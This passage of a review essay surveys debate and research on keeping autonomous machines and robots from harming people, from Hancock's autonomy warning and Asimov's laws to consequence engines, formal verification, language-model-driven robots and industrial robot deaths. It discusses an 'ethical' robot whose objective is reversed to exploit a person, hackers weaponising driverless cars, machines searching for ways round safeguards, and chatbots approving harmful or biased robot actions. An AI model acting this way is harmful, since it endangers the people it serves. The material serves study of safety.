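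The proof also depends on the machine's model of the world, which Saisubramanian and colleagues expect to be incomplete. If a robot's model has no rugs in it, the robot can correctly prove that crossing the floor is permissible and then dirty a rug. So if the software is correct, Bringsjord's method could prevent a robot from ever choosing an action that its rules forbid, but it could not rule out harms that the model omits.

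Still, Bringsjord has a point about precision, since Jones and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about what counts as harm. A designer who has not specified which actions count as adverse has nothing definite to check the machine against. Bringsjord has also argued for putting ethical control into a self-driving car's operating system, where it could constrain the other programs on board.

Salmon's second commentary, "controlling the demon", stresses an "urgent need for controls". In a 2019 article for *The Conversation*, he, Hancock and Tony Carden had already called for controls on the people who develop advanced AI, controls inside the systems, such as decision rules, and controls in the wider world, such as regulation and monitoring. With such a mixture, one kind may work where another fails. For example, a regulator can require companies to report accidents and withdraw a faulty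 product even if nobody has proved anything about its software.

Controls can also depend on a person acting at the moment of danger. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's policy statement *AI guardrails for human use* says that people need to be able to override AI actions, particularly where safety is at stake. They also need to know when to trust a system and understand what it can and cannot do. But if Hancock is right about speed, even a well-informed person will sometimes be too late to use the override.

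### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and recommends that designers usually aim for a high level of both. In a digital camera, for example, the software sets the focus and exposure while the photographer composes the picture and decides when to take it.

He also allows for exceptions at either extreme. An airbag has to inflate before a person could decide anything, so the computer needs full control. Full human control is appropriate for riding a bicycle or playing the piano because the person wants to master the skill. He warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control, since people also make deadly mistakes when a machine does too little to stop them.

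One of his examples is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief. The patient presses a button when she wants more of the drug, and the pump gives doses only within limits set by hospital staff. As long as the pump works and the staff have set it correctly, she cannot give herself an overdose by pressing the button repeatedly. An overdose could still result if a nurse entered the wrong limit.

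The pump also avoids the problem Hancock raised about drivers. The patient doesn't have to watch for rare failures, because she presses the button only when she is in pain, and the dose limit works even if she is confused or half asleep. A driver supervising automatic steering is much worse off, because her control helps only if she notices a problem in time. The two designs might look equally good on a chart that shows only how much control each person has. So high human control protects people best when it consists of decisions they can make well, such as choosing a goal, setting a limit or pressing a button when in pain.

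*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* makes a similar recommendation for AI agents. It claims that systems that retain some human control have a better balance of risk and benefit, but the size of the advantage depends on the task, the degree of autonomy and what the people involved do. The difference between the pump and the car shows why this qualification is important.

Yvonne Rogers, another of the nine commentators, also belongs on this side of the debate. In a passage quoted by *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (2025), she says the aim of human-centred AI is to design systems that enhance people's abilities and improve their experiences instead of replacing them. But many useful systems do both. A driverless taxi replaces a driver and gives a blind passenger more independence, so a designer who wants to enhance human abilities still has to decide whose abilities to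 enhance.

Shneiderman shows that designers can increase automation without making a machine independent in Hancock's sense, but not that they will. A company that saves money by removing its human operators may prefer a design with less human control even when a better combination of control and automation is available.

### Harper's washing machine

Harper objects to the claim that learning leads to self-awareness. He knows of no human factors research that demonstrates it, and says Hancock cites none. He thinks Hancock took the idea from AI researchers, who hold it along with some cognitive scientists and philosophers.

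To find out what the claim would involve, Harper asks when people call themselves self-aware. He thinks they do so when they are conscious of their intentions, as when a person says "I am about to do this" because she wants advice. He therefore uses intentions as a measure of self-awareness and applies it to a washing machine.

The machine presumably has no intentions while workers are assembling it or taking it apart. Suppose it acquires them after someone has switched it on and it has done enough washing to learn. If it is aware of its intentions, it must be able to comment on them and sometimes disavow them, for example by announcing that it did not intend to do the washing. Awareness therefore involves choice, and a machine with a choice might, like a teenager, refuse to work.

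Harper then asks why it would refuse, and suggests that it might want to do something else, such as the hoovering, or might like to be a search engine or play games. He expects readers to find this fatuous, and says that claims about self-aware machines lead to this kind of speculation. He argues that machines like us would have to be willful and able to walk away. Hancock doesn't seem to imagine them doing this, so it is unclear what he means by "like us".

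This is an effective demand for an explanation, since Hancock's claim is about machines that learn and Harper is entitled to choose a simple one. But the example is funny largely because a washing machine can do almost nothing except wash. If a system can perform many tasks, there are sensible answers to the question of what it would do instead. Harper has shown that learning alone is not enough for self-awareness, at least in a machine this limited, but other learning machines might still become self-aware.

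Harper also argues that AI researchers make the mistake because computer scientists tend to think of a program as separate from the data it processes, so they expect a successful program to be general. Statisticians, he says, instead regard AI systems as statistical engines that answer particular questions from particular data. He thinks the computer scientists are mistaking the program for the machine. In his view, the AI systems of his time, such as search engines and intelligent vacuum cleaners, succeeded because each stuck to a specific task.

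Harper's claim about narrow tasks has not held up. A single assistant built on a language model can now search the web, comment on slides and write software. It is still a statistical engine, which suggests that a system can fit the statisticians' description and also be general. Such assistants sometimes refuse requests, but because their developers trained them to, so refusing in words is weak evidence of the kind of choice Harper had in mind. His doubts about self-awareness could still be right, since a machine may do many things without being aware of any of them.

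### Autonomy as a social product

Victor Kaptelinin's commentary is titled "The social production of technological autonomy". The idea that people produce a machine's autonomy fits the examples in this debate. A driverless taxi can work alone in one district because engineers mapped the streets, a regulator granted a permit, and the company chose to run it without a driver. If any of them had chosen differently, the same car would have less autonomy.

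On this view, autonomy grows through a series of decisions, and people can reverse some of them, for example by withdrawing a permit. It is also easier to say who could have avoided a harm, because identifiable people chose to give the machine each new freedom. However, nobody may have chosen the overall result. One company removes its safety drivers to match a competitor, customers get used to the lower price, and a year later it is expensive for any company to bring the drivers back.

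Public opinion also affects these decisions, and Kieslich focuses on how it influences the adoption of autonomous agents, leaving aside the technical question of whether machines will exceed human intelligence. People who see strengths and opportunities may expect too much, while those who see weaknesses and threats may become too afraid. Drivers who expect too much of a car stop watching the road, and excessive fear can keep a useful system from people it would have protected, as de Winter worried in 2019.

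Kieslich agrees with Hancock that AI's growth is unstoppable, though he expects it to have sudden social consequences. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Kaptelinin's view. The most plausible compromise is that no single government or company can stop AI's growth in general, but many of them can stop a particular use. Hancock's measures would then have to apply to uses, such as driving or medicine, where somebody has the authority to impose them.

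Two other commentators questioned the terms of the debate. Loren Terveen put quotation marks around "autonomous" in his title and asked what we should worry about and what we should do. John Carroll asked whether people should look forward to "autonomous others" at all. Carroll is known for scenario-based design, in which designers write stories about how people will use a system before building it. Hancock's warning would benefit from this method, because anyone writing such a story has to specify who is harmed, by what action, and what somebody could have done about it.

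### From learning to self-awareness to harm

Hancock needs two inferences, one from learning to self-awareness and one from self-awareness to adverse action. Both are weak as they stand.

In the technical sense, a machine learns if its performance at some task improves with experience. A spam filter can learn to recognise spam very well without needing to become aware of anything, and more of the same training need not change that. To get from learning to self-awareness, Hancock would have to add that some tasks are easier for a system that represents itself, and that learning will eventually produce such a representation.

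The addition is plausible for some machines. A robot that has to reach around obstacles does better with a model of its own arm. But that model is only information about a part of the robot. Harper's kind of self-awareness also requires the robot to have intentions, to comment on them and sometimes to disavow them. The claim that sufficiently difficult tasks would require these abilities too would need its own evidence.

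A self-aware machine would still need a motive for acting against its human partner, and the ability to do so. People are self-aware, and most of them don't attack anyone on a given day. Self-awareness might even make a machine safer. If a robot could tell its co-worker what it was about to do and ask for advice, as the people in Harper's example do, the co-worker could object before it moved. The autopilot on the China Airlines flight would have been less dangerous had it been able to explain what it was doing.

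Hancock could fall back on the weaker claim that learning might lead to self-awareness, which might lead to catastrophe. Even a small probability of catastrophe can justify precautions, but he would then have to weigh their benefits against their drawbacks. If a measure against an unlikely catastrophe also delays a system that would prevent many ordinary deaths, de Winter's objection applies in full. Measures with few drawbacks, such as keeping records of what a system did, are much easier to justify on these grounds than a ban.

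### The warning without self-awareness

Much of Hancock's warning doesn't depend on self-awareness. *Agency in Humans and AI* describes how a person can give an AI system a goal and constraints and let it work out the means. Those means may have negative side effects, and if the system acts quickly or its human partner isn't watching, nobody will stop it. A robot vacuum cleaner already meets these conditions.

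More determined opposition doesn't require self-awareness either. A chess program blocks its opponent's plans and takes her pieces, although few people suppose it knows that it is playing. A system that treats a safeguard as an obstacle to its goal may look for a way round it in much the same way. Harper cites Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) for the computer scientists' view of self-awareness, but Russell argues there that a machine's competence makes it dangerous, whether or not it is conscious. Learning that a program is conscious does not change a prediction that it will carry out a destructive plan.

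The philosopher Michael Wheeler also separates these worries in *Autonomy*. For him, the most vivid fear is of an artificial superintelligence whose self-generated goals diverge from ours. He distinguishes this from the arguably more pressing worry that people will hand over control to machines with no such goals. People can hand over control to quite simple machines. Bryson (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, denies that systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots, are autonomous at all. Even if she is right, a user who gives such a system their bank account password has given it the power to harm them.

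The warning therefore still applies, but in a different form. If the danger comes from giving up control to systems with incomplete models, it has already begun, and it grows as people delegate more. People could wait for signs of self-awareness, and rely on ordinary engineering until then, only if the danger began with self-awareness. The danger from delegation is also easier to investigate, because we can find out what a system was allowed to do and what its model left out, whereas there is no agreed test for whether a machine is aware of its intentions.

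Without self-awareness, Hancock's prediction that machines will become independent and resemble us loses most of its support, as does any existential threat that depends on it. A highly competent system with the wrong goal might still be an existential threat, for the reason Russell gives. The choice between these versions affects the design of safeguards. A machine with an incomplete model needs limits on how much damage it can do by mistake. A machine that searches for ways around its limits needs stronger limits, because it will tend to find any gap the designers left.

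### Hancock's reply and a later question

Hancock answered the nine commentaries in "Advisory adumbrations about autonomy's acceptability". An adumbration is a faint sketch of something to come, which is a modest description of such large predictions. The title also emphasizes acceptability, and we can ask whether people should accept an autonomous washing machine or taxi without deciding whether it will ever be aware of itself.

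In "Are humans still necessary?" (2023), Hancock questioned whether people belong at the center of technological systems. He suggested that we put ourselves there because each of us experiences the world from inside a single consciousness. Meanwhile, human contributions to automated and artificially intelligent systems are becoming increasingly peripheral. Shneiderman and Rogers want designers to keep people at the center, but Hancock doubts that people are guaranteed that place.

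The tests for adverse actions are poorly suited to this concern. Suppose a hospital automates one task after another, and each change leaves patients slightly better off, so no single change is an adverse action. After some years, the staff may have lost the skills they would need if the system failed, and patients would then be worse off than if the hospital had left some of the tasks to people. An investigator who compared each step only with the one before it would find nothing wrong. To detect the harm, she would have to compare the whole series with a different series the hospital could have chosen.

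## Robots programmed not to harm people

The most direct way to keep a robot from harming people would be to program it not to. Isaac Asimov imagined this in his short story "Runaround" (1942), where every robot follows three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey people unless an order conflicts with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others.

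Asimov's laws cause trouble even in fiction. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* retells "Runaround", in which a robot called Speedy is ordered to collect selenium. Toxic gas near the selenium threatens to destroy Speedy, so it retreats. Once the threat recedes, it returns to carry out the order, and it ends up going round in circles. Its custodians break the deadlock by putting themselves in danger, which triggers the First Law.

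Asimov's First Law would be hard to program into a robot because it doesn't define harm. The law also requires a robot to prevent harm to people, which is harder than not injuring them because the robot has to watch everyone else's actions as well as its own.

### Harm as a change in the world

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to make the easier demand precise enough for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. In one of their examples, a software robot ordered to reduce disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files.

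They considered having the program prove that each action is harmless before taking it, much as Bringsjord later demanded, but judged this computationally intractable. Instead they proposed two kinds of constraint. The stricter is *dont-disturb(C)*, where C is a logical sentence such as "every file has a copy on tape". If W₀ describes the world at the start and Wⱼ describes it after the plan's jth action, the plan satisfies the constraint when

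if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ, for every step j

Here Cθ is the sentence C applied to particular objects, such as one file, and ⊨ means that the description on the left implies the sentence on the right. The formula means that whatever was true of a file at the start must stay true throughout.

The milder constraint, *restore(C)*, only requires C to be true again when the plan ends. For example, a program might uncompress old mail to search it and compress it again afterwards. The user's orders override a *restore* constraint but not a *dont-disturb* constraint.

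Suppose the planner considers deleting a paper that has no copy on tape. It checks the effects of deletion against every constraint and finds a conflict. It can copy the paper to tape before deleting it, or reject the deletion and look for another way to free up space. If there is no other way, it refuses the order. The check is quick, and within its assumptions the method makes the forbidden action impossible, which is the strongest sense of "designed out".

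The drawback is that this planner defines harm narrowly, as making a sentence on the user's list false when it was true at the start. If the list mentions the user's files but not her calendar, the program may wipe the calendar.

The definition also uses the state of the world when the robot starts as its baseline. This makes sense under Weld and Etzioni's assumptions that the robot has complete and correct information, that its actions have predictable effects and that nothing else changes the world. The starting state is then also what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. On a street, other things change the world too. A pedestrian who is safe now may be hit by a bus in three seconds, and a robot that compares the future only with the present can't tell whether it caused the difference.

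Weld and Etzioni left largely open the First Law's other demand, that a robot not let people come to harm through its inaction. A robot could apply its constraints to people's behavior as well as its own, but it would not know what those people were trying to do and might tidy up while they were still working. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find such vigilance "extremely annoying". The robot might also neglect its work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

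### A robot that steps in

Twenty years later, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that did intervene. Their main addition was a *consequence engine*, a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that runs alongside its ordinary controller. The engine starts from the current positions of everything the robot is tracking and simulates each action the robot could take next, including what nearby robots or people would do. Another component scores how dangerous each result is, and a short rule uses the scores to limit which actions the controller can choose.

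One example of the rule involves a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. Outcomes are scored 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

| Robot's next action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for her. In this case, it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

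The bump helps her by the counterfactual test described earlier, since it lowers her danger from 10 to 4, but only if she really was about to fall. If the probability of a fall is p, her expected danger when the robot stands still is 10p, so the bump makes her safer only when p is above 0.4. The rule ignores p and treats one simulated future as certain, so a robot that predicts falls too readily would knock into people who were going to stop at the edge.

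The experiments used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The "hole" was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the consequence engine and received every robot's position from a tracking system. Robot H represented the person. It could not detect the hole, but it had ordinary obstacle avoidance, so A could divert it by moving into its path.

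The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed. In the half second between updates, it could simulate about 300 seconds, enough to test 30 possible actions for ten seconds each. A had too many options to score by hand, as in the table, so a formula scored them. It favored positions near A's goal, but when another robot was in imminent danger, it favored moving towards that robot more strongly.

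In the first trial, A was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, H drove straight at the hole, and in every run A left its route, headed H off and then continued to its goal.

The third trial added another stand-in for a person, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. A now did much worse. Winfield (2014), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, gives the counts for the 33 runs:

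| Robots rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

In the 14 complete failures, A had enough time to save one of the robots, but the videos showed that it dithered. It started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned, and lost the time it needed. The engine started again at every update and kept no record of the rescue already under way. This design had helped in the second trial, because frequent new predictions corrected the errors in earlier ones. But when two robots were in nearly equal danger, a tiny change in their positions could reverse A's choice. A succeeded mostly when one robot happened to be in danger slightly before the other.

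Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethics, not engineering, should determine whom to save. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one person, but the robot could still have picked one at random, which favors nobody, and stuck to its choice instead of changing course halfway. A reader commenting on Winfield's post quoted a passage from Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots break exact ties this way. The designers could therefore probably have prevented most of the 14 failures, though the robot as built could not.

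The successes also depended on H always swerving when something came close. A person might instead stop, step over A, or trip on it and fall into the hole. A's world model was also fixed in advance, so A could not have dealt with a second hole that appeared during a run.

### Reversing the rule

A robot that can work out how to help someone can also work out how to hurt them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how much of a helpful robot's program has to change to make it harmful. They used a guessing game modelled on the street swindle in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. Two places on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. One humanoid robot played a human who did not know which button was right. An identical robot, which did know, acted as the human's assistant.

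About once a second, the assistant inferred from the player's direction of travel which button she was heading for. It then predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It assumed that she would go wherever it pointed. The desirability of each result was

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the player's final distance in metres from the wrong button. Standing on the wrong button gives her a score of about 0.08, and standing a metre away from it gives almost 1. The assistant took the action with the highest score, provided the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

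Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line that determines whose score counts and whether to maximize or minimize it.

| Version | What it maximizes | Player heads for right button | Player heads for wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Player's score | Does nothing | Points to the right one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Gets there first and blocks her | Goes to the right one and lets her lose |
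| Aggressive | Minus the player's score | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

The aggressive version of the robot is the ethical version with its objective reversed. It needs the same knowledge of the game and the same predictions about the player, and it exploits the trust that makes the ethical version useful.

In the 2016 paper, Vanderelst and Winfield still supported building ethical robots, but argued that engineering could not prevent their misuse and that laws would have to. They were more pessimistic in the conference version (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018). They worried that manufacturers might secretly program robots to exploit users, that owners or technicians might choose bad settings, and most of all that hackers might turn a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. Encryption and hard-coded rules would help, but not against the most determined attackers. They concluded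 that the risks raise "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid them, even if it has no explicit ethics. Leaving out the ethical rule would therefore still leave the ability to predict people's movements, which is the part most useful to an attacker. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that explicit rules concentrate a robot's behavior in a few lines of code, which makes the robot easier to turn into a weapon. But the scoring rule in their own experiment is so short that an attacker who already controlled the robot could probably write one from scratch.

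Their result better supports adding protection that doesn't depend on the scoring rule. For example, a weak motor limits the force a robot can apply, so it would still protect people if someone reversed the robot's goals by changing a sign in the software.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification can find faults like a misplaced minus sign. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking to verify the consequence engine. In model checking, a computer explores every possible run of a program, whereas the experiment with two robots in danger had sampled only 33 runs.

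In one test, they examined the engine by itself. They gave it four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four results: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human is in a collision, and the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 in all. The model checker established that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole only when it predicts the same for every other action. An engine with a reversed sign would fail this check.

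In another test, Dennis and colleagues put the engine into a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and at each step each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They also proved that if the robot registers that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, she never falls in.

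An attempt to prove that nobody falls into the hole failed. A probability calculation showed that the first human never falls in, but the second does about 72% of the time. At the start neither human is in danger, so the rule allows the robot to head for its goal. It moves to the far corner, which puts the hole between it and the second human. When she approaches the edge, the robot no longer has a straight path to her.

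The robot obeyed its rule throughout, but the engine evaluates one action at a time and, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge, cannot detect that a harmless move now may leave only harmful ones later. The second human's falls were largely avoidable, because a robot that considered its next two moves could have waited on the near side of the hole. The probability calculation revealed this defect because it covered what happened to the people, which the proof could not do because it compared the program only with the rule.

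The program in the proof also differed from the one in the arena. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the verification replaced the first robot's numerical scores with logical reasoning about how bad each outcome was and who suffered it. The proof therefore doesn't show that the physical robots would behave correctly. More generally, such a proof shows that a program follows its rule within its model of the world, but not that the model is accurate. The safe-distance rule for driverless cars, discussed later, has the same limitation.

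Proving that a robot follows a rule also doesn't show that the rule is right. Dennis and colleagues note that their rule treats an outcome as equally bad in every context and always puts people before robots, so a robot may not save itself from destruction by moving even slightly too close to someone. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one way to check a rule, an "ethical Turing test" that compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's.

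However, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, doubt that expert opinion can settle such questions. They point out that experts notoriously disagree, and they cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's intuitions. This is a serious problem for dilemmas such as which of two people to rescue, but less so for the ordinary case of a robot that could easily and safely save somebody, where hardly anyone would disagree.

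### Must an autonomous machine be ethical?

Roboticists who work on consequence engines tend to make modest claims about them. According to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, such a robot weighs only one kind of moral consideration, consequences, which is much less than choosing the right action all things considered. Hooker (2018) goes much further in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, arguing that a machine that is autonomous in the full sense cannot act unethically.

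His argument has four steps:

1. Behavior is an action only if we can explain it by the agent's reasons as well as by physical causes. A mosquito's bite is not an action, because the mosquito has no reasons.
2. Reasons are universal. If they justify my action, they justify the same action for everyone to whom they apply.
3. Unethical behavior fails this test. Someone who lies because it is convenient is endorsing a policy under which everyone lies when it is convenient. But then nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer be convenient.
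4. The reasons behind unethical behavior are therefore incoherent and cannot explain it, so it isn't an action. A machine that truly acts must be acting ethically.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Suppose a woman lies to avoid an argument and expects her husband to believe her. Those reasons explain the lie, even if she would be horrified by a world in which everyone did the same. Her reasoning may be selfish or inconsistent, but she still chose to lie for a reason. If inconsistent reasons can explain behavior, unethical actions are possible for machines as well as people.

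Even if the argument succeeds, it offers little protection against harm. Hooker imagines a household robot that wrecks the living room furniture between chores. On his theory, the wrecking is not an action, so the owner may install a fix without violating the robot's autonomy. But the furniture is damaged whether the episode counts as an unethical action or a malfunction. Hooker accepts that some machines will turn out badly and asks for safeguards against malfunction, as with any other machine, so his thesis doesn't establish that a particular robot is safe to buy.

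A machine with flawless ethics could also harm someone because it was wrong about the facts. In their later paper, Kim and colleagues say that ethical principles set the conditions an action must meet, while observation has to establish whether it meets them. Robot A, for instance, assumed that H would continue in a straight line. If a robot wrongly assumed the same about a person, it might have an excellent reason to bump into her and still hurt her needlessly.

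It may also be hard to find out what a machine's reasons are. Hooker suggests training a neural network to produce reasons for its output and then testing whether those reasons are ethically acceptable. But a network could learn to produce acceptable reasons that have little to do with what caused its behavior. Jones and colleagues raised a similar doubt about the written reasoning of computer-use agents. Hooker's proposal would still be useful as a filter, because a robot that cannot give an acceptable reason for an action probably shouldn't take it.

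### Robots that take orders in ordinary language

Hooker's imaginary robot refuses to wash the dishes and, when its owner asks why, explains that water would rust its joints. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have since made such conversations easy to produce. Roboticists also use these models to turn spoken requests into plans. In one method, SayCan, the designers give the robot a fixed set of actions, such as "go to the table", and the model estimates how likely each one is to advance the task.

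Language models appear to solve Weld and Etzioni's problem with unlisted harms. They are trained on a vast amount of text about what hurts or upsets people, so nobody has to write a separate constraint for every object a system might damage. It is unclear whether the models apply that knowledge when their actions could cause harm.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested four chatbots on 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail, poisoning and sabotage at work. They told the chatbots that a language model was controlling a robot with arms, a camera and the ability to speak, and asked them to rate how difficult each task was. In another version of the prompt, they also asked whether each task was acceptable. They ran each version once per chatbot, using the systems available in December 2023.

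Four of the 31 tasks, such as sorting people into criminals and non-criminals by appearance, were also impossible to do properly. The last column of the table counts errors on these four tasks under each of the two prompts, so the maximum is eight.

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
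| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was moving people's mobility aids into a corner without their permission. It was also Copilot's only error of this kind. Someone who can't walk unaided can't leave the room without their wheelchair or walking frame. Azeem and colleagues quote wheelchair users who compare breaking a wheelchair to breaking their legs.

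The wording of the task probably contributed to the error. Moving objects into a corner sounds like tidying, and the prompt described tasks by the objects to be moved rather than by the type of harm. Consistent with this explanation, all four chatbots rejected a task called "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Orders given to a robot will usually resemble the shower-room instruction, because few people name the offense when they ask for help with it.

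The instruction may also be innocent. A care worker who wants to mop the floor could ask a robot to move the walking frames out of the way without realising that this would strand their owners. Weld and Etzioni's constraints could handle this case. A *restore* constraint would have the robot put the frames back after the mopping, and a *dont-disturb* constraint would keep them within reach during it. But somebody would have to think of walking frames in advance. The chatbots didn't need their designers to do this, but they still made the mistake. A robot could use both methods, with fixed constraints for the harms that designers can list and a language model for the rest.

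The counts of "feasible" ratings are weaker evidence. Azeem and colleagues treat a "feasible" rating for a harmful task as a form of approval, but a chatbot that rates blackmail as feasible may only be correctly answering a question about difficulty. Such a rating becomes dangerous if the robot's software acts on feasibility alone. The comparison between the two prompts is more useful. Adding one question about acceptability to the prompt led the chatbots to reject more harmful tasks, though every chatbot still made some errors.

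The study's figures should not be read as error rates for current robots, because no robot moved during the tests and chatbots have become far more capable since 2023. The study also ran each prompt only once, so it does not show how consistently a chatbot makes a given mistake.

Azeem and colleagues consider a system unsafe after a single dangerous failure, until its makers have found and corrected the cause. They compare this with aircraft testing, where a design can't fly if a critical part fails in even a small sample. A perfect score proves much less than a failure does, because a robot that mishandled 9% of harmful requests would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing a test of 31 requests drawn at random (0.91³¹ ≈ 0.05). Safety benchmarks for robots therefore need to be very large before a perfect score means much, and an average over that many tests can hide a rare failure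 that would seriously injure someone.

In another part of the study, which involved no harmful instructions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 unfinished statements from a robot's point of view and measured how likely it was to choose different completions. When a cleaning robot had to predict the state of someone's room, the model gave "dirty" a probability of at least 0.8 if the occupant was described as "gypsy", but not if the word was "Romani", although both words refer to the same people. When a robot needed somebody to cook dinner, the model almost always favored asking a person without a disability over someone with one, even when the disability had no bearing on cooking.

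These results fit the definition of an adverse action better than the 31 tasks do, because nobody told the model to treat anyone differently. The unequal treatment would also be harder for a human partner to notice. An office manager who sees a robot clean one room more often than another has no reason to suspect that a word in the occupant's description caused it.

Azeem and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested was safe for general-purpose use on a robot. They suggest that makers who cannot show that a robot is safe in general could instead test it for a particular setting and set of tasks. The robot would then operate autonomously only within those limits. For example, a robot that only carries sealed boxes between two shelves would not need information about what walking frames are for, as long as its makers kept walking frames and the people who use them out of its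 path.

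## Industrial robots that share a workspace with people

An industrial robot is usually a programmable arm that welds, lifts or sorts parts. It makes far fewer decisions than the robots in the previous section, and factories have rarely relied on it to work out whether it was about to hurt someone. They first kept people out of its reach, and later limited how hard it could hit people who had to work beside it.

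### Deaths within the robot's reach

In January 1979, Robert Williams, aged 25, was working at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where a one-ton robot fetched parts from storage. According to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*, the robot began running slowly and Williams reportedly climbed into the storage rack to get parts by hand. The robot's arm struck him in the head and killed him. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that the robot kept working and that nobody found him for another 30 minutes.

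A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay Williams's family $10 million. The family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. If that is right, the robot could not have avoided hitting Williams because it had no way to detect a man in the rack. Its makers could have prevented the accident by fitting the rack's entrance with a switch that cut the power, as was already familiar on other factory machines.

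Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless". He found 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. Thirty-four involved stationary robots, such as arms fixed to the floor. In 32 of the 41, the robot hit or caught the worker while moving under its own power. Six deaths involved die-casting or injection-moulding robots, four involved forklifts, four involved welding machines and three involved presses.

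At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. Where the records describe the job, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. People do these jobs because the robot has stopped or is working badly, and a stationary robot can look switched off when it is only waiting for a signal. In one case Layne describes, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it.

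Layne's count of deaths is probably too low. NIOSH earlier reported 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more in a shorter period, and Layne suspects that his keywords missed some cases. The number of deaths barely changed over the years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, but a comparison of American deaths with worldwide installations can't establish this.

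Injuries are more common than deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports in the United States, calls for guards that can detect a single hand or arm, and for measures that prevent the loss of fingers once contact has occurred.

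### Keeping people and robots apart

The traditional safeguard is a fence with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. The robot cannot hit anyone outside a sound fence, but somebody eventually has to go in. That person should first perform a lockout, which means shutting off the power and locking the switch so nobody can turn it back on. In the first robot death that NIOSH investigated, in 1984, a worker had entered the cell of a die-casting robot without doing this. Lockout ranks low in engineers' order of preference because a worker clearing the fifth jam of a shift may be tempted to skip it.

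A *safety-rated monitored stop* lets people enter the shared area without a full shutdown. The robot halts when someone enters, and a monitoring system checks that it stays still. "Safety-rated" means that the monitoring meets a reliability standard, typically that no single fault can disable it. In hand guiding, a related arrangement, the worker moves the arm by hand.

If the robot has to keep moving while people are nearby, it can maintain a minimum distance from them. Laser scanners or cameras track where people are, and the robot slows or stops early enough to be still before anyone reaches it. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the system needs half a second to detect her and stop the arm. In that time she covers 0.8 metres, and an arm approaching her at up to 1 metre per second may cover another 0.5 metres. The system must therefore begin responding when she is at least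 1.3 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error. This works well for a worker who walks past now and then, but if she has to hand parts to the robot, it will hardly ever move.

### How fast may a robot hit a hand?

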